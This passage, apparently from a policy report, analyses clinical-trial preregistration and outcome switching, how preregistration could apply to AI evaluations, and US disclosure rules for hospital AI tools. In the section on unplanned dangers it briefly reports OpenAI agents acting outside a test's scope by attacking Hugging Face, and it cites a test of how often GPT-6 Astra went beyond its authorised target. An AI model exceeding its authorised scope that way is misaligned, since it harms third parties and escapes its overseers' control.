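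They considered several other explanations for the decline. Showing that a drug beats an existing treatment is harder than showing that it beats a placebo, but the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). Drug companies also stayed involved, sponsoring or supplying 23 of the 25 later trials, which if anything should have made positive results more likely.

The decline in successes is just as clear among trials whose main measure was deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events. By a rough sorting of the study's tables, successes in this group fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Excluding the other trials matters because they used intermediate measures, such as blood pressure and artery thickness, which are easier to improve than death rates, and they made up 16 of the earlier trials but only 4 of the later ones.

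But Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their study can't show that registration caused the decline. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

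The dates of the trials are another reason for caution. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many probably registered partway through. Registering partway through still commits researchers before they publish, but less firmly than filing a plan before the first patient enrols.

Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same years would remove the effect of trial dates, but researchers who choose to register may also be more careful in other ways. Requiring registration for a random half of trials would have been a better test, but the journals applied their rule to everyone at once.

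The 8% success rate also seems unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found a significant benefit on the main measure in 33 (28%) of 120 very large trials across medicine. Choosing the main measure after seeing the results probably explains part of what Kaplan and Irvin found, but nobody knows how much.

### Comparing plans with articles

Registration also let outsiders measure outcome switching directly. In 2009 Mathieu and colleagues published a check of 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology that had appeared in leading journals in 2008. The editors' rule was three years old by then, yet NEJM Clinician reports that 28% of the trials were not registered, 14% were registered only after they finished, and 12% were registered with no main measure or an unclear one.

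Of the 147 trials with an adequate registry entry, 46 (31%) showed some discrepancy between the registered main measure and the published one. Mathieu and colleagues could tell which result the change favoured in only 23 of these, and in 19 of the 23 it favoured a statistically significant one. The sample is small, but innocent mistakes should not lean so heavily in one direction.

The COMPare project (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) went further and tried to get articles corrected. It examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It compared the measures reported in each article with those in the protocol from before the trial, if that was public, and otherwise with those in the registry entry. It did not penalise researchers who had changed a measure and said so. CONSORT, the standard guidelines for reporting trials, allows such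 changes if the article declares and explains them.

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. That figure overstates the problem because it includes discrepancies in secondary measures, and most trials have many of those. Researchers correctly reported 76% of the planned main measures and 55% of the secondary ones. The articles on 13 trials (19%) omitted at least one planned main measure. Researchers also added 365 new measures without identifying them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

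Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of them:

- *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs, 31 in total.
- *The Lancet* printed 16 out of 20, after an average of 150 days.
- *Annals of Internal Medicine* posted all five online and printed some of them.
- *The BMJ* posted both of its letters online and formally corrected one trial.

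The editors gave different reasons. *The New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the registry and the protocol. That comparison took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial, so very few doctors are likely to make it. *JAMA* considered inaccurate registry entries more of a problem for the people who ran the registries. Editors at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification is important but "is not an altar at which to worship", and that registry entries are often vague or out of date.

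The editors were right about vague registry entries, as the COVID-19 trials later confirmed. *The New England Journal of Medicine* also reported 27 of 28 main measures correctly, the best record of the five journals. But it and *JAMA* both claimed they had no space to report every planned measure, which is harder to defend because both had found space for unplanned ones.

In a companion paper, also called *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 of the research teams they had criticised. Some teams cited a separate protocol, not open to the public, that supposedly listed different measures from the registry. One blood-pressure trial had several conflicting lists of measures, filed in different places at similar dates. A team that can choose between several "registered" plans has not committed to any of them. Another team, which had assessed depression and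 anxiety at intervals over two years, objected that the project had counted each date as a separate measure and so found 21 unplanned measures. The critics were judging replies to their own criticism, so their low opinion of the replies deserves some scepticism.

Later studies have found roughly the same amount of switching. The 2023 systematic review combined results from 70 articles covering 6,314 studies, almost all medical, and estimated that 29% to 37% had a discrepancy in a main measure. The rate varied so widely between articles that a new article of the same kind could plausibly find anything from 10% to 68%. Newer articles did not report lower rates than older ones, though the review's literature search ended in December 2019. Many of the articles did not report whether researchers had disclosed the changes, so the rate of *undeclared* switching may be lower.

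Later studies found similar results. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 gastroenterology trials (27%), most often a different date of measurement. In the COVID-19 study, 45 of 102 clearly defined main measures differed between the registry and the publication, and no researchers justified the change. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (2024) found that the main measures completely disagreed in 27% of publications and partly disagreed in another 21%. Only four publications gave specific reasons.

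Just giving someone the plan may not help much either. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* describes an experiment in which researchers sent registry information to the peer reviewers of submitted articles, hoping they would catch discrepancies. Sending the information had no detectable effect.

### Late results and missing fines

The 2007 Act also created a duty to publish results. Registration alone does not stop a researcher from hiding an unwelcome result by never reporting it. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, identified 4,209 trials that had to report under the new regulations by September 2019. Only 1,722 (41%) had submitted results on time, and 2,686 (64%) had submitted them at all.

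The median trial took 424 days to report, only 59 more than the law allows. Companies were more likely to report on time than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, perhaps because they have staff whose job is to follow such rules. The US government did worst, meeting the deadline for 31% of its trials. DeVito and colleagues calculated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion in fines, but they found no record of any fine.

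In April 2026 the FDA, the US drug regulator, reported that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov, compared with 36% in the 2019 data. The drop may not reflect better reporting, because the two analyses may have covered different kinds of trial. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* also notes that the agency did not say what period it had examined. Some results are posted late, so an older set of trials will have fewer missing results than a recent one even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

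Results can also differ between the registry and the journal. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the late-stage trials they checked from high-impact journals.

Enforcement has been slow and mild. Morgan Lewis' *Fourteen Years Later, FDA Flexes Its Clinicaltrials.gov Enforcement Authority* (2021) reported that the FDA issued its first formal notice of noncompliance in 2021. By April 2026, the agency had sent 232 preliminary notices in 13 years and eight formal ones, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. None had led to a civil penalty, Columbia Gorge News reported. The FDA's list, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, still showed no fines in July.

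The FDA has chosen this approach deliberately. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, asked it to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored the formal ones. In its February reply, the FDA (2024) agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused the request for fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

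The FDA has become more active in 2026. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. In October it sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Formal notices do seem to get attention, since six of the eight on its list have a response letter beside them, dated three to ten months after the notice. It is too early to know whether reminders work as well.

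Europe has a similar problem. Pkhakadze (2026) reports in *Key Finding* that only 48% of trials there post results within the legal time limit. The European Medicines Agency is planning new enforcement measures. A 2018 assessment put compliance with European rules at 49.5%, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

Companies do better when a regulator has asked for a particular study. The FDA sometimes approves a drug on the understanding that the company will study it further. RAPS's *Study* (2026), a report from a society for regulatory professionals, found that companies completed this work for nearly nine in ten of these drugs and published the vast majority of the results in the registry or elsewhere. These companies know that the FDA is waiting for a specific answer, and they will probably need its approval again. The comparison is loose, because the figures include results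 published outside the registry and may include results published after the one-year deadline.

### Which features did the work

Four features of registration plausibly matter: the fixed date, the public record, journals' power to refuse unregistered trials, and outsiders' comparisons of registered plans with published articles. No study has tested them separately.

The fixed date is essential because a list of measures written after the trial could include only the ones that worked. The registry must also keep old versions. ClinicalTrials.gov lets researchers amend their entries but keeps every earlier version. Goldacre's team used this history to find what each plan contained before its trial began. In the 2023 review, articles that compared publications with the latest version of the entry tended to find fewer discrepancies than articles that used the original version. The difference could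 be due to chance, but it is consistent with some researchers editing their plans to match their results.

The public record made it possible to check the trials. Goldacre's team found a public protocol dated before the trial began for only 29 of the 67 trials it checked, and relied on registry entries for the others. Without a public registry, an outsider would have needed permission from each research team, and teams with something to hide would have had little reason to give it.

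The journals' refusal to publish unregistered trials probably got more researchers to register than the threat of fines did. ClinicalTrials.gov contained more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, most of them outside the scope of the 2007 Act. Funders and other countries' laws also required registration, and some researchers wanted to recruit patients through the site, so the journals' rule doesn't account for all of these registrations. Researchers also haven't always followed the rule. *Registration and primary outcome reporting in behavioral health trials* (2022) examined 136 trials whose protocols were published in *BMC Public Health* and found that only 68 had registered in advance.

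Outsiders supplied most of the evidence of misreporting, but they had little power to change anything. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute runs a public tracker, *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, which names overdue trials and the fines the government could have imposed. Goldacre's team wrote 58 letters and got 23 of them published. This fits poorly with the four premises behind mandated disclosure, because competent people read the statements and found the discrepancies, yet the people responsible often faced no consequences. Kaplan and Irvin's heart trials may be the exception because the funder insisted on registration and was closely involved in the research, so it could influence the trials before publication.

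### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

AI developers have at least as much freedom to choose a measure as medical researchers had before 2000. The maker of the hypothetical summarising tool could choose from 20 error rates by combining four definitions of an error with five units of count. The incentive is similar too, since the company that runs the test also sells the product. Switching test setups, such as the harnesses behind GPT-6 Astra's two scores, is much like switching from six months to three years in a trial.

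AI tests are faster and cheaper to repeat than large clinical trials. The team behind the blood-pressure trial with conflicting lists told its critics that 13 authors and 44 collaborators had spent almost a decade on the work. ARC Prize's best run of Astra with the adapted harness cost about $18,800. A drug company can hardly run a large trial in secret to see which measure works and then register a second one, because hundreds of patients and doctors would know about the first. An AI developer could test its product privately, register the measure on which it scored best the next day, and run the official test the day after. The registration date would be genuine, but the developer would already have a good idea of the result.

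If the official test used new items, registration would still stop the company from benefiting from luck, but not from choosing a definition that reliably makes its product look good. "Severe errors per 100,000 words", for example, would give a tiny number every time. Medicine has this weakness too, but nearly everyone accepts some of its measures, such as deaths from any cause, as important. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for summaries of medical records.

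Cheap tests also help critics check AI claims. An outsider with a modest budget can rerun a public benchmark on a model that is on sale, but can't rerun a ten-year heart trial. Registration is therefore most useful for AI claims that outsiders can't check this way, such as those based on private patient records or expensive studies with human participants.

AI products also change much faster than drugs. A pill sold today contains the same molecule as the one in the trial, so a result can remain useful for decades. A software company might update its summarising tool every week, and a registered test of version 4.2 would be only limited evidence about version 4.9. If every update needed a new registration, such a company would file about 50 near-identical plans a year, and few people would read them. If only major updates needed one, companies would have an incentive to call their updates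 minor.

The hardest difference to overcome may be that medical researchers need a journal to accept their work, while an AI developer can publish a score on its own website within minutes. Hospitals could refuse to consider unregistered scores when buying software, benchmark organisers could refuse to list them, and regulators could treat them as unsubstantiated. Each of these measures would cover only part of the market, and the journals' response to COMPare suggests that organisations with such a rule may not want to enforce it.

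## Registering AI evaluations in advance

Registering an AI evaluation, like registering a medical study, fixes the main measure before anyone knows the score, which publishing a method can't do. Registration can also expose tests that a company never reported, because outsiders can see when a registered plan has no result and ask about it.

Public plans for AI evaluations are still rare. Reuel and colleagues audited 635 benchmarks and found no registration link for any of them, although their database misses some of what evaluators publish. In several papers from 2026, researchers did register their tests of language models, and these papers are useful examples of how to do it.

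### Filing a plan in two stages

To guard against misleadingly high scores, machine-learning researchers fit candidate models on a training set, choose between them on a validation set, and use a separate test set once, at the end. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues argue in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) that this is not enough, because researchers can still choose a question that makes their model look good. Their example is predicting how widely people share social media posts. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least 10 reposts can be right almost 100% of the time, mainly because few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both during training could publish only the near-100% figure without misusing the test set.

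Hofman and colleagues propose a form with two phases. Before training any model, the researcher completes phase A by stating the research question, the outcome to predict, the inputs, how the training and test sets will be built, any data to remove or transform, the metric and its threshold, and the simpler methods to compare against. The researcher may first look at the structure of the data, such as how many values are missing, but not at how the inputs relate to the outcome. In the worked example, where the task is to predict who survived the Titanic, the researcher promises to set aside a random 20% of passengers for the test and to remove anyone with missing data.

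The researcher completes phase B after training and validation but before opening the test set. The phase B form records the exact model and settings, any earlier use of the test data, any secondary analyses, and all changes since phase A. The Titanic researcher reports dropping sex and age from the inputs. The form permits such changes, but readers can see them and judge their effect.

The sample answer on metrics lists several joined by "OR", presumably to illustrate the options. A developer who filed that answer would keep much of the freedom that registration is supposed to remove, so a regulator would have to require one main metric.

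### Six students and a depression survey

Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the form in separate 90-minute sessions. Their task was to predict teenage depression from a 2016 survey of American high-school students, with 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible predictors.

The students found it hard to commit to definite choices, such as which variables to use or how to transform them, and the researchers had to remind several of them to do so. One student registered a plan to replace missing answers with the mean, later decided that the most common answer would be better, but kept to the mean because of the plan. Five of the six saw benefits in registration, and four said it would discourage people from choosing outcomes or metrics after seeing results.

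The researchers then asked what the students would do if the test score were disappointing. Three said they would follow the plan. The other three described going back to the test data in ways that would bias the score unless they reported doing so. These three were trained researchers who had just filled in the form, yet they had missed its most important rule. A law that only required companies to file a form would probably run into the same misunderstanding, as well as deliberate evasion.

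This study tested whether people can use the form. It can't show that registration makes results more accurate, because no comparison group worked without the form. All six students came from one university department. The researchers controlled access to the test data, so the students faced no real temptation to reuse it, and none of them had a product to sell.

### Registered reports and PREP-Eval

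NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 that tried a stricter version, in which reviewers decided whether to accept a paper before its authors ran the experiments. The organisers argued in *The pre-registration experiment* that researchers are rewarded for beating the best existing score and tend to omit negative results, so other groups waste time repeating the same experiments.

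In psychology, papers accepted this way are called registered reports. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 standard papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard papers. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less selective publication, fewer false positives, or both plausibly explain part of the gap. But researchers choose the format, and they may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they doubt.

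The comparison also measures more than the effect of registration. A journal that accepts a registered report commits to publishing it before seeing the result, which removes much of the researchers' reason to manipulate that result. An AI developer that registers a plan still has a reason to do so, because a high score increases sales. The psychology figures therefore probably overstate how much registration alone would reduce misleading AI claims.

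*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts registration to AI evaluation. Its protocol has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and review. The evaluator files a time-stamped plan at the end of the third phase and a final report at the end of the sixth, which explains any departures from the plan. The evaluator can make the plan public or share it only with a review board or another trusted party.

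Carro and colleagues think PREP-Eval will help small and medium-sized teams most. They warn that it does not suit very short deadlines, which many model launches probably have, or routine tests with settled methods. They illustrate the protocol with six cases, but five are existing studies that they fitted to it afterwards and the sixth is hypothetical. There is no evidence yet that evaluators who follow PREP-Eval report more honestly.

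### A plan for models that did not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to stop researchers from secretly running a test before they register it. The researcher registers the whole procedure and a rule for which models qualify, then runs the procedure on the first qualifying model that any developer releases afterwards. Nobody outside the developer can have tried the procedure on that model before registration.

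Their concern is with researchers who use language models as measuring instruments, to label documents for example, and who reword the prompt until they get the result they want. Thomas and colleagues therefore built two tasks with no real effect to find:

- Models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, were AI-generated.
- Models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The later day should have won about half the time.

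The study tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings. A configuration counted as a successful "hack" if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

Thomas and colleagues first ran these configurations on 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On 25 March 2026 they registered their datasets, configurations, thresholds and model-selection rule. xAI released the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, GPT 5.4, six failed on Grok 4.20. By late May, five more models had followed. Across all 20 models, a configuration that hacked one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%).

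Seven cases are a small sample. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for six out of seven would run from about 49% to 97%. Thomas and colleagues also disclose that their registered list of earlier models omitted GPT 5.4. According to the full results, all five hacks would have failed if the study had started from the preceding model, GPT 5.3, so including GPT 5.4 did not inflate the result.

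The diary result needs more caution because a model that guessed at random would pick the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. By a count of the study's table, 44 of 184 usable diary scores (24%) crossed the threshold, compared with 27% when the same configuration had hacked the previous model. A hack on one model barely predicted a hack on the next, which suggests that many of the diary hacks were luck. Hacks persisted more in the reviews, where 12% of scores crossed the threshold overall and 26% did so after a hack on the previous model. The study is therefore better evidence that registration removes lucky results than that it removes configurations with a lasting bias.

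Waiting for a newer model would not have been enough, because at least one configuration hacked four of the six models released after the registration. The wait for the next model would also have been short, averaging 14.5 days for a researcher who registered on a random day during the study period.

### What a company would file, and when

A legal duty could apply when a company wants to advertise a figure as the result of a registered test. The maker of the summarising tool, for example, would name one main measure and fill in everything except the results on the one-page method statement in advance. If it had not chosen a product version, the statement would include a rule for choosing one. The company could still advertise other figures if it labelled them as unregistered.

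The duty would also need a deadline for publishing the result of every registered plan. Without one, the company could register its plan honestly, get a bad score and not publish it, as many clinical researchers have done.

The timing of the filing matters a great deal:

| Filing deadline | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Choosing a measure because the finished model does well on it | The company may not know what the product will do, and it can train the model to suit the registered test |
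| Before the final test | Changing the measure after seeing the final score | Earlier private runs may have revealed roughly what the score will be |
| Before release | Changing the measure after launch | The company may already know every score |

A deadline set only at release would accomplish very little. The best arrangement is probably close to the form Hofman and colleagues designed, with a short filing of the main measure before training and a detailed filing before the final test. A company that builds its product on somebody else's model has no training stage of its own, so it could make the short filing before it starts comparing versions of the product.

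### Keeping the plan secret but fixed

Companies may not want rivals to read their plans months before a launch, and a detailed plan for a bioweapons test could be dangerous. A cryptographic hash lets a company commit to a plan without showing it. A hash function such as SHA-256 converts a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, changing one letter produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file that matches. The procedure would be:

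1. The company writes its plan and adds a long random string.
2. It calculates the hash and sends only the hash to a public registry, which records the date.
3. It runs the test.
4. It publishes the result, the plan and the random string, and anyone can recalculate the hash and compare.

Plans on a standard form would be easy to guess, so without the random string a rival could hash every likely version until one matched. Two experiments in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) used a similar procedure. The researchers committed to secret random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, before contacting Claude Opus 5, and revealed them afterwards. Few evaluators do this, and *PRML*, a funding pitch by the developer of a hash-based registration tool, puts adoption close to zero.

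A matching hash proves only that the plan existed by the recorded date, so someone outside the project has to record the date. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the researchers saved one set of rules to their own software repository 18 seconds before launching the test. They drafted another while its test was running, but before anyone had read the outputs. The paper discloses both facts, but readers have to rely mainly on the researchers' own records. People can alter the dates in a repository they control, so a regulator should not accept such dates as proof.

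Redacting a registered document also makes it fail the hash check. The release of *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, includes hashes of 15 registration documents. The researchers replaced the author line in six of them for anonymous peer review, and those copies no longer matched their hashes, even though nothing of substance had changed. A developer that removed one dangerous detail from a plan would face the same problem. Hashing each section separately, with its own random string, would let readers verify every section except the redacted one.

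Companies will also have good reasons to change plans. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, describes an automatic check that rejects even a one-character edit to the registered file. To fix a flaw, Zhang creates a new version with its own hash, keeps the old one, and flags any results that depend on the change. Even an honest list of changes can be hard to follow if it is long. Lu and colleagues logged 147 amendments, with a one-line summary of each, in their audit of scoring choices. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) comes with an index of which version of the plan governs each analysis, and regulators could require a similar index.

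The log should also record what the company knew when it made each change. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a study of AI research agents, includes an amendment that counted a pilot as the first official run. The researchers disclose that they made it after seeing the results of three later runs, which readers would not have learned from a date alone.

### Private runs, fifty plans and new benchmarks

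Carro and colleagues use the term covert "post-registration" for running a test privately and registering it afterwards. They hope outside feedback on plans will discourage this, because reviewers may demand changes that make the earlier result useless. But a company could often rerun a cheap AI test privately with those changes.

Borrowing the idea behind the study by Thomas and colleagues should work better. A developer builds its own model, so it can't wait for one it has never seen, but it can commit to test items that do not exist yet. The maker of the summarising tool could register its plan on 1 March and promise to test on the records of patients admitted in April. Private runs on older records would no longer guarantee a lucky score or let the company train on the answers. For tests that cannot use future data, an independent body could keep the items secret until the developer files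 its plan.

Even with new records, the company could still pick a measure that always looks good, such as errors per word. A regulator could ask the company to declare all earlier runs of similar tests and penalize false answers. Such a record might look like the one kept for *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), which had five public registrations and a log of every time its researchers accessed real outcome data. A dishonest company could falsify its log, but investigators could compare it with the company's computing records and internal messages.

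A company could also register fifty plans and advertise only the one that worked. As with the 20 measures of the useless heart drug, at least one would probably succeed by luck. Secret hashes make this harder to detect, because outsiders can't tell whether fifty strings represent fifty different products or fifty versions of the same test. Thomas and colleagues point out that existing registries have partial defences. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and OSF, another registry, makes plans public after an embargo. A legal registry could go further: it could link every filing to a company and product, and require the company to reveal all fifty plans by a fixed date. Any advertisement based on one of them would have to state how many were registered.

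A company may have good reason to register many plans, since developers run hundreds of legitimate tests on general-purpose models. It should therefore mark in advance the few results it intends to use as headline claims. If it marks all of them, readers will at least know how many results it could choose from.

Sometimes a useful benchmark appears after a company has filed its plan. The company should be allowed to use it, because customers may care about it more than the registered one. Before running the benchmark for the first time, the company could file a supplementary plan that fixes the model version and test setup. If the model finished training before the benchmark's questions existed, leaked answers would be much less of a worry than usual. A company that has already run the benchmark could still publish the score, but only as an unregistered result.

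### Dangers nobody planned for

The most serious objection to registration is that testers often find dangers by following up on strange behavior. Systems can act outside the scope of a test, as OpenAI agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If testers had to register every idea, they might spend less time probing the model and ignore whatever did not fit the plan.

Carro and colleagues reply that evaluators who register a plan can still change course if they explain why. Registration only shows which decisions they made in advance and which they made along the way. This answers the objection in principle, but a badly designed law could still discourage exploration. If regulators punished every departure from a plan, company lawyers would tell testers to follow it exactly. The rule in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* is more sensible, because a change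 invalidates the result only if it goes unrecorded.

A legal duty could also treat reassuring and alarming results differently. Testers who discover a danger should report it immediately, whether or not they had registered a plan. Companies have strong reason to avoid false alarms, so false reassurance is usually the greater risk. Registration is more valuable for reassuring claims, such as OpenAI's figure of 0% for how often GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target. Readers would trust that figure more if OpenAI had fixed the scenarios, the number of trials and the definition of going beyond the target before it ran the test.

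## Are compelled disclosures made and read? Hospital software and hiring tools

Registering AI tests in advance is still mostly a proposal, but two American rules have required disclosures about AI products for long enough to provide evidence of how such requirements work. Since January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required suppliers of hospital software to explain their predictive tools to users. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish bias audits of some AI hiring tools. Both rules provide evidence about the second and third premises in the case for disclosure, which are that those legally required to disclose their methods do so fully and truthfully, and that someone competent reads the disclosures and acts on them.

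The results so far are discouraging. The federal government is repealing the HTI-1 duty, partly because it believes clinicians rarely opened the statements. In New York, researchers found that most of the employers they checked had posted nothing.

### Thirty-one facts about each tool

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. According to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, so a condition of certification reaches nearly every hospital.

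HTI-1 applied to software that learns patterns from data and helps clinicians make decisions, such as a sepsis alert or a score for a patient's risk of returning to hospital. For each tool, the supplier had to give users 31 "source attributes", a list that people soon called a model card. According to ONC's guidance, *Decision support interventions*, the duty covered another company's tool if the supplier offered it as part of a certified product. Tools that a hospital built itself or bought separately did not need a card.

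Sixteen of the 31 facts covered who built and paid for the tool, its purpose, uses to avoid, its training data, and the steps taken to make it fair. The other 15 covered validation, performance and upkeep. The table groups the facts, based on the criterion in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025).

| Subject | What the supplier had to state | Method or value? | Could the supplier mark it "not available"? |
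|---|---|---|---|
| External validation (4 facts) | The data source or clinical setting, who ran the test, which groups of patients the data represented, and the process | Method | Yes |
| Performance on data from the same source as the training data (2) | Validity and fairness | Value | No |
| Performance on outside data (2) | Validity and fairness | Value | Yes |
| Effect on patients (1) | References to studies of outcomes such as deaths or length of stay | A pointer to other work | Yes |
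| Monitoring (2) | How, and how often, the supplier monitors validity and fairness | Method | No |
| Performance on the hospital's own data (2) | Validity and fairness | Value | Yes |
| Updates (2) | How the tool is updated, and how often the supplier updates it and corrects its performance | Method | Yes |

HTI-1 therefore required more disclosure of methods than California's SB 53, which requires only summaries. But a supplier could mark 11 of the 15 facts as unavailable. If it had never tested its tool on outside patients, it could leave the external validation section blank and still comply. A hospital could at least learn from the blank that nobody had checked whether the tool worked elsewhere.

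The larger weakness was that suppliers could choose their own measures of "validity". For an alert, many report the AUROC, which is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5 and perfect ones 1. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital and got 0.63 when they judged it once per hospital stay. When they judged its predictions over windows of 4 to 24 hours, they got 0.72 to 0.76 for the same model at the same hospital. (Epic objected that hospitals tune the model before using it.)

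A supplier could have entered any of these figures on an HTI-1 card. The rule did not specifically require it to state the definition of sepsis, the unit of count or the time window. A conscientious supplier might have included them in its description of external validation, but "retrospective validation at three academic hospitals" would arguably have satisfied the rule.

In 2022, before HTI-1 compelled disclosure, Jonathan Lu and colleagues at Stanford compared Epic's documents for 12 predictive models with the items that published reporting guidelines recommend. The typical document contained roughly 40% of the items that applied to it. This provides a baseline, but someone would need to repeat the comparison with cards written after January 2025 to find out whether HTI-1 improved the documents.

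### Did anyone open the cards?

In December 2025, ONC, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed removing the duty, and it finalised the removal in October 2026 in the HTI-5 rule. The duty ends on 28 December 2026, as does the supplier's separate duty to manage the risks of its predictive tools.

The proposal, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), cites evidence that the cards went unread. Software suppliers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them while treating patients, and the agency knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed any of the facts. The agency concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals would find the information valuable when choosing tools.

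The suppliers' report is plausible, because a nurse responding to a sepsis alert is not going to read about the demographic make-up of the training data. But it came from a trade association that represents the companies required to write the cards and wanted the duty removed. The association's letter was dated April 2025, less than four months after the duty began. The proposal does not cite any count of how often users opened a card.

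The lack of public evidence is even weaker support. Records of who opened a card would mostly be in suppliers' and hospitals' systems, and HTI-1 did not require anyone to publish them. The public would have seen no evidence of use even if hospitals opened the cards every day. Research on the cards' effects would also have taken longer than the 12 months between the start of the duty and the proposal.

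Usage counts were a reasonable thing to ask for, because the same proposal gives some for a different feature. To show that doctors used software for combining patients' medication lists, ASTP/ONC cited suppliers' test reports from 2024, including Epic's figure of 66 million medications. The cards were too new to appear in those reports, but the agency could have waited for a year of data or asked the three largest suppliers how many people had opened a card.

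The agency also had reasons for the repeal that did not depend on whether people read the disclosures. A January 2025 executive order told agencies to review and, where appropriate, undo actions based on the previous administration's AI policy. Suppliers complained that the duty applied to them but not to other technology companies selling similar tools. The complaint was fair, but it could equally support extending the duty to those companies, which ASTP/ONC said it had no legal power to do.

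The agency's proposal would have eliminated 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to a comment letter from the California Attorney General's Office (2026). The final rule eliminates 14, which *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes as a significant scaling back. Despite opposition, the final rule still removes the model card requirements.

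### Clinicians were probably the wrong readers to count

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on AI in healthcare, reports that a large majority of public comments on the issue opposed removing the cards. Some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. These teams could ask for the card before a tool went live and later compare the supplier's figures with the tool's performance.

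Their argument fits Fung and colleagues' finding that older disclosure rules tend to work when people receive the information as part of a decision they already make. The decision to have a sepsis alert is usually made by a hospital committee rather than a clinician on a ward. The committee makes it perhaps once every few years, and its members have time to read a few pages. One careful reader on that committee could affect the treatment of thousands of patients, so the cards could be valuable even if few people view them.

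ONC's criterion also supports the commenters. It required the software to let "a limited set of identified users" switch on decision-support tools. A hospital would probably give that power to a few informatics staff and senior clinicians, and ONC most needed to measure their use of the cards. However, the agency had also promoted HTI-1 as a way for "clinical users" to assess the algorithms they relied on, so it was reasonable to ask whether clinicians were doing so.

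The cards appeared inside the software, which a hospital normally gets after signing the contract. A hospital choosing between two suppliers' record systems might therefore not see the cards in time, but one that already had a system could read the card for an additional tool before deciding whether to activate it. A rule written for purchasers would have required the cards to be posted on a public website.

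There is some evidence that hospitals have staff who could use such information. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to do these checks.

The survey predates the cards, so it can't show that anyone read them. It suggests that the commenters were describing real teams, at least in richer hospitals. But teams with the data and statisticians to test a tool locally need the supplier's figures least. The remaining 39% probably needed the cards more, and may have had nobody to read them. The commenters' case is more plausible than the agency's, but neither side gave a count of readers.

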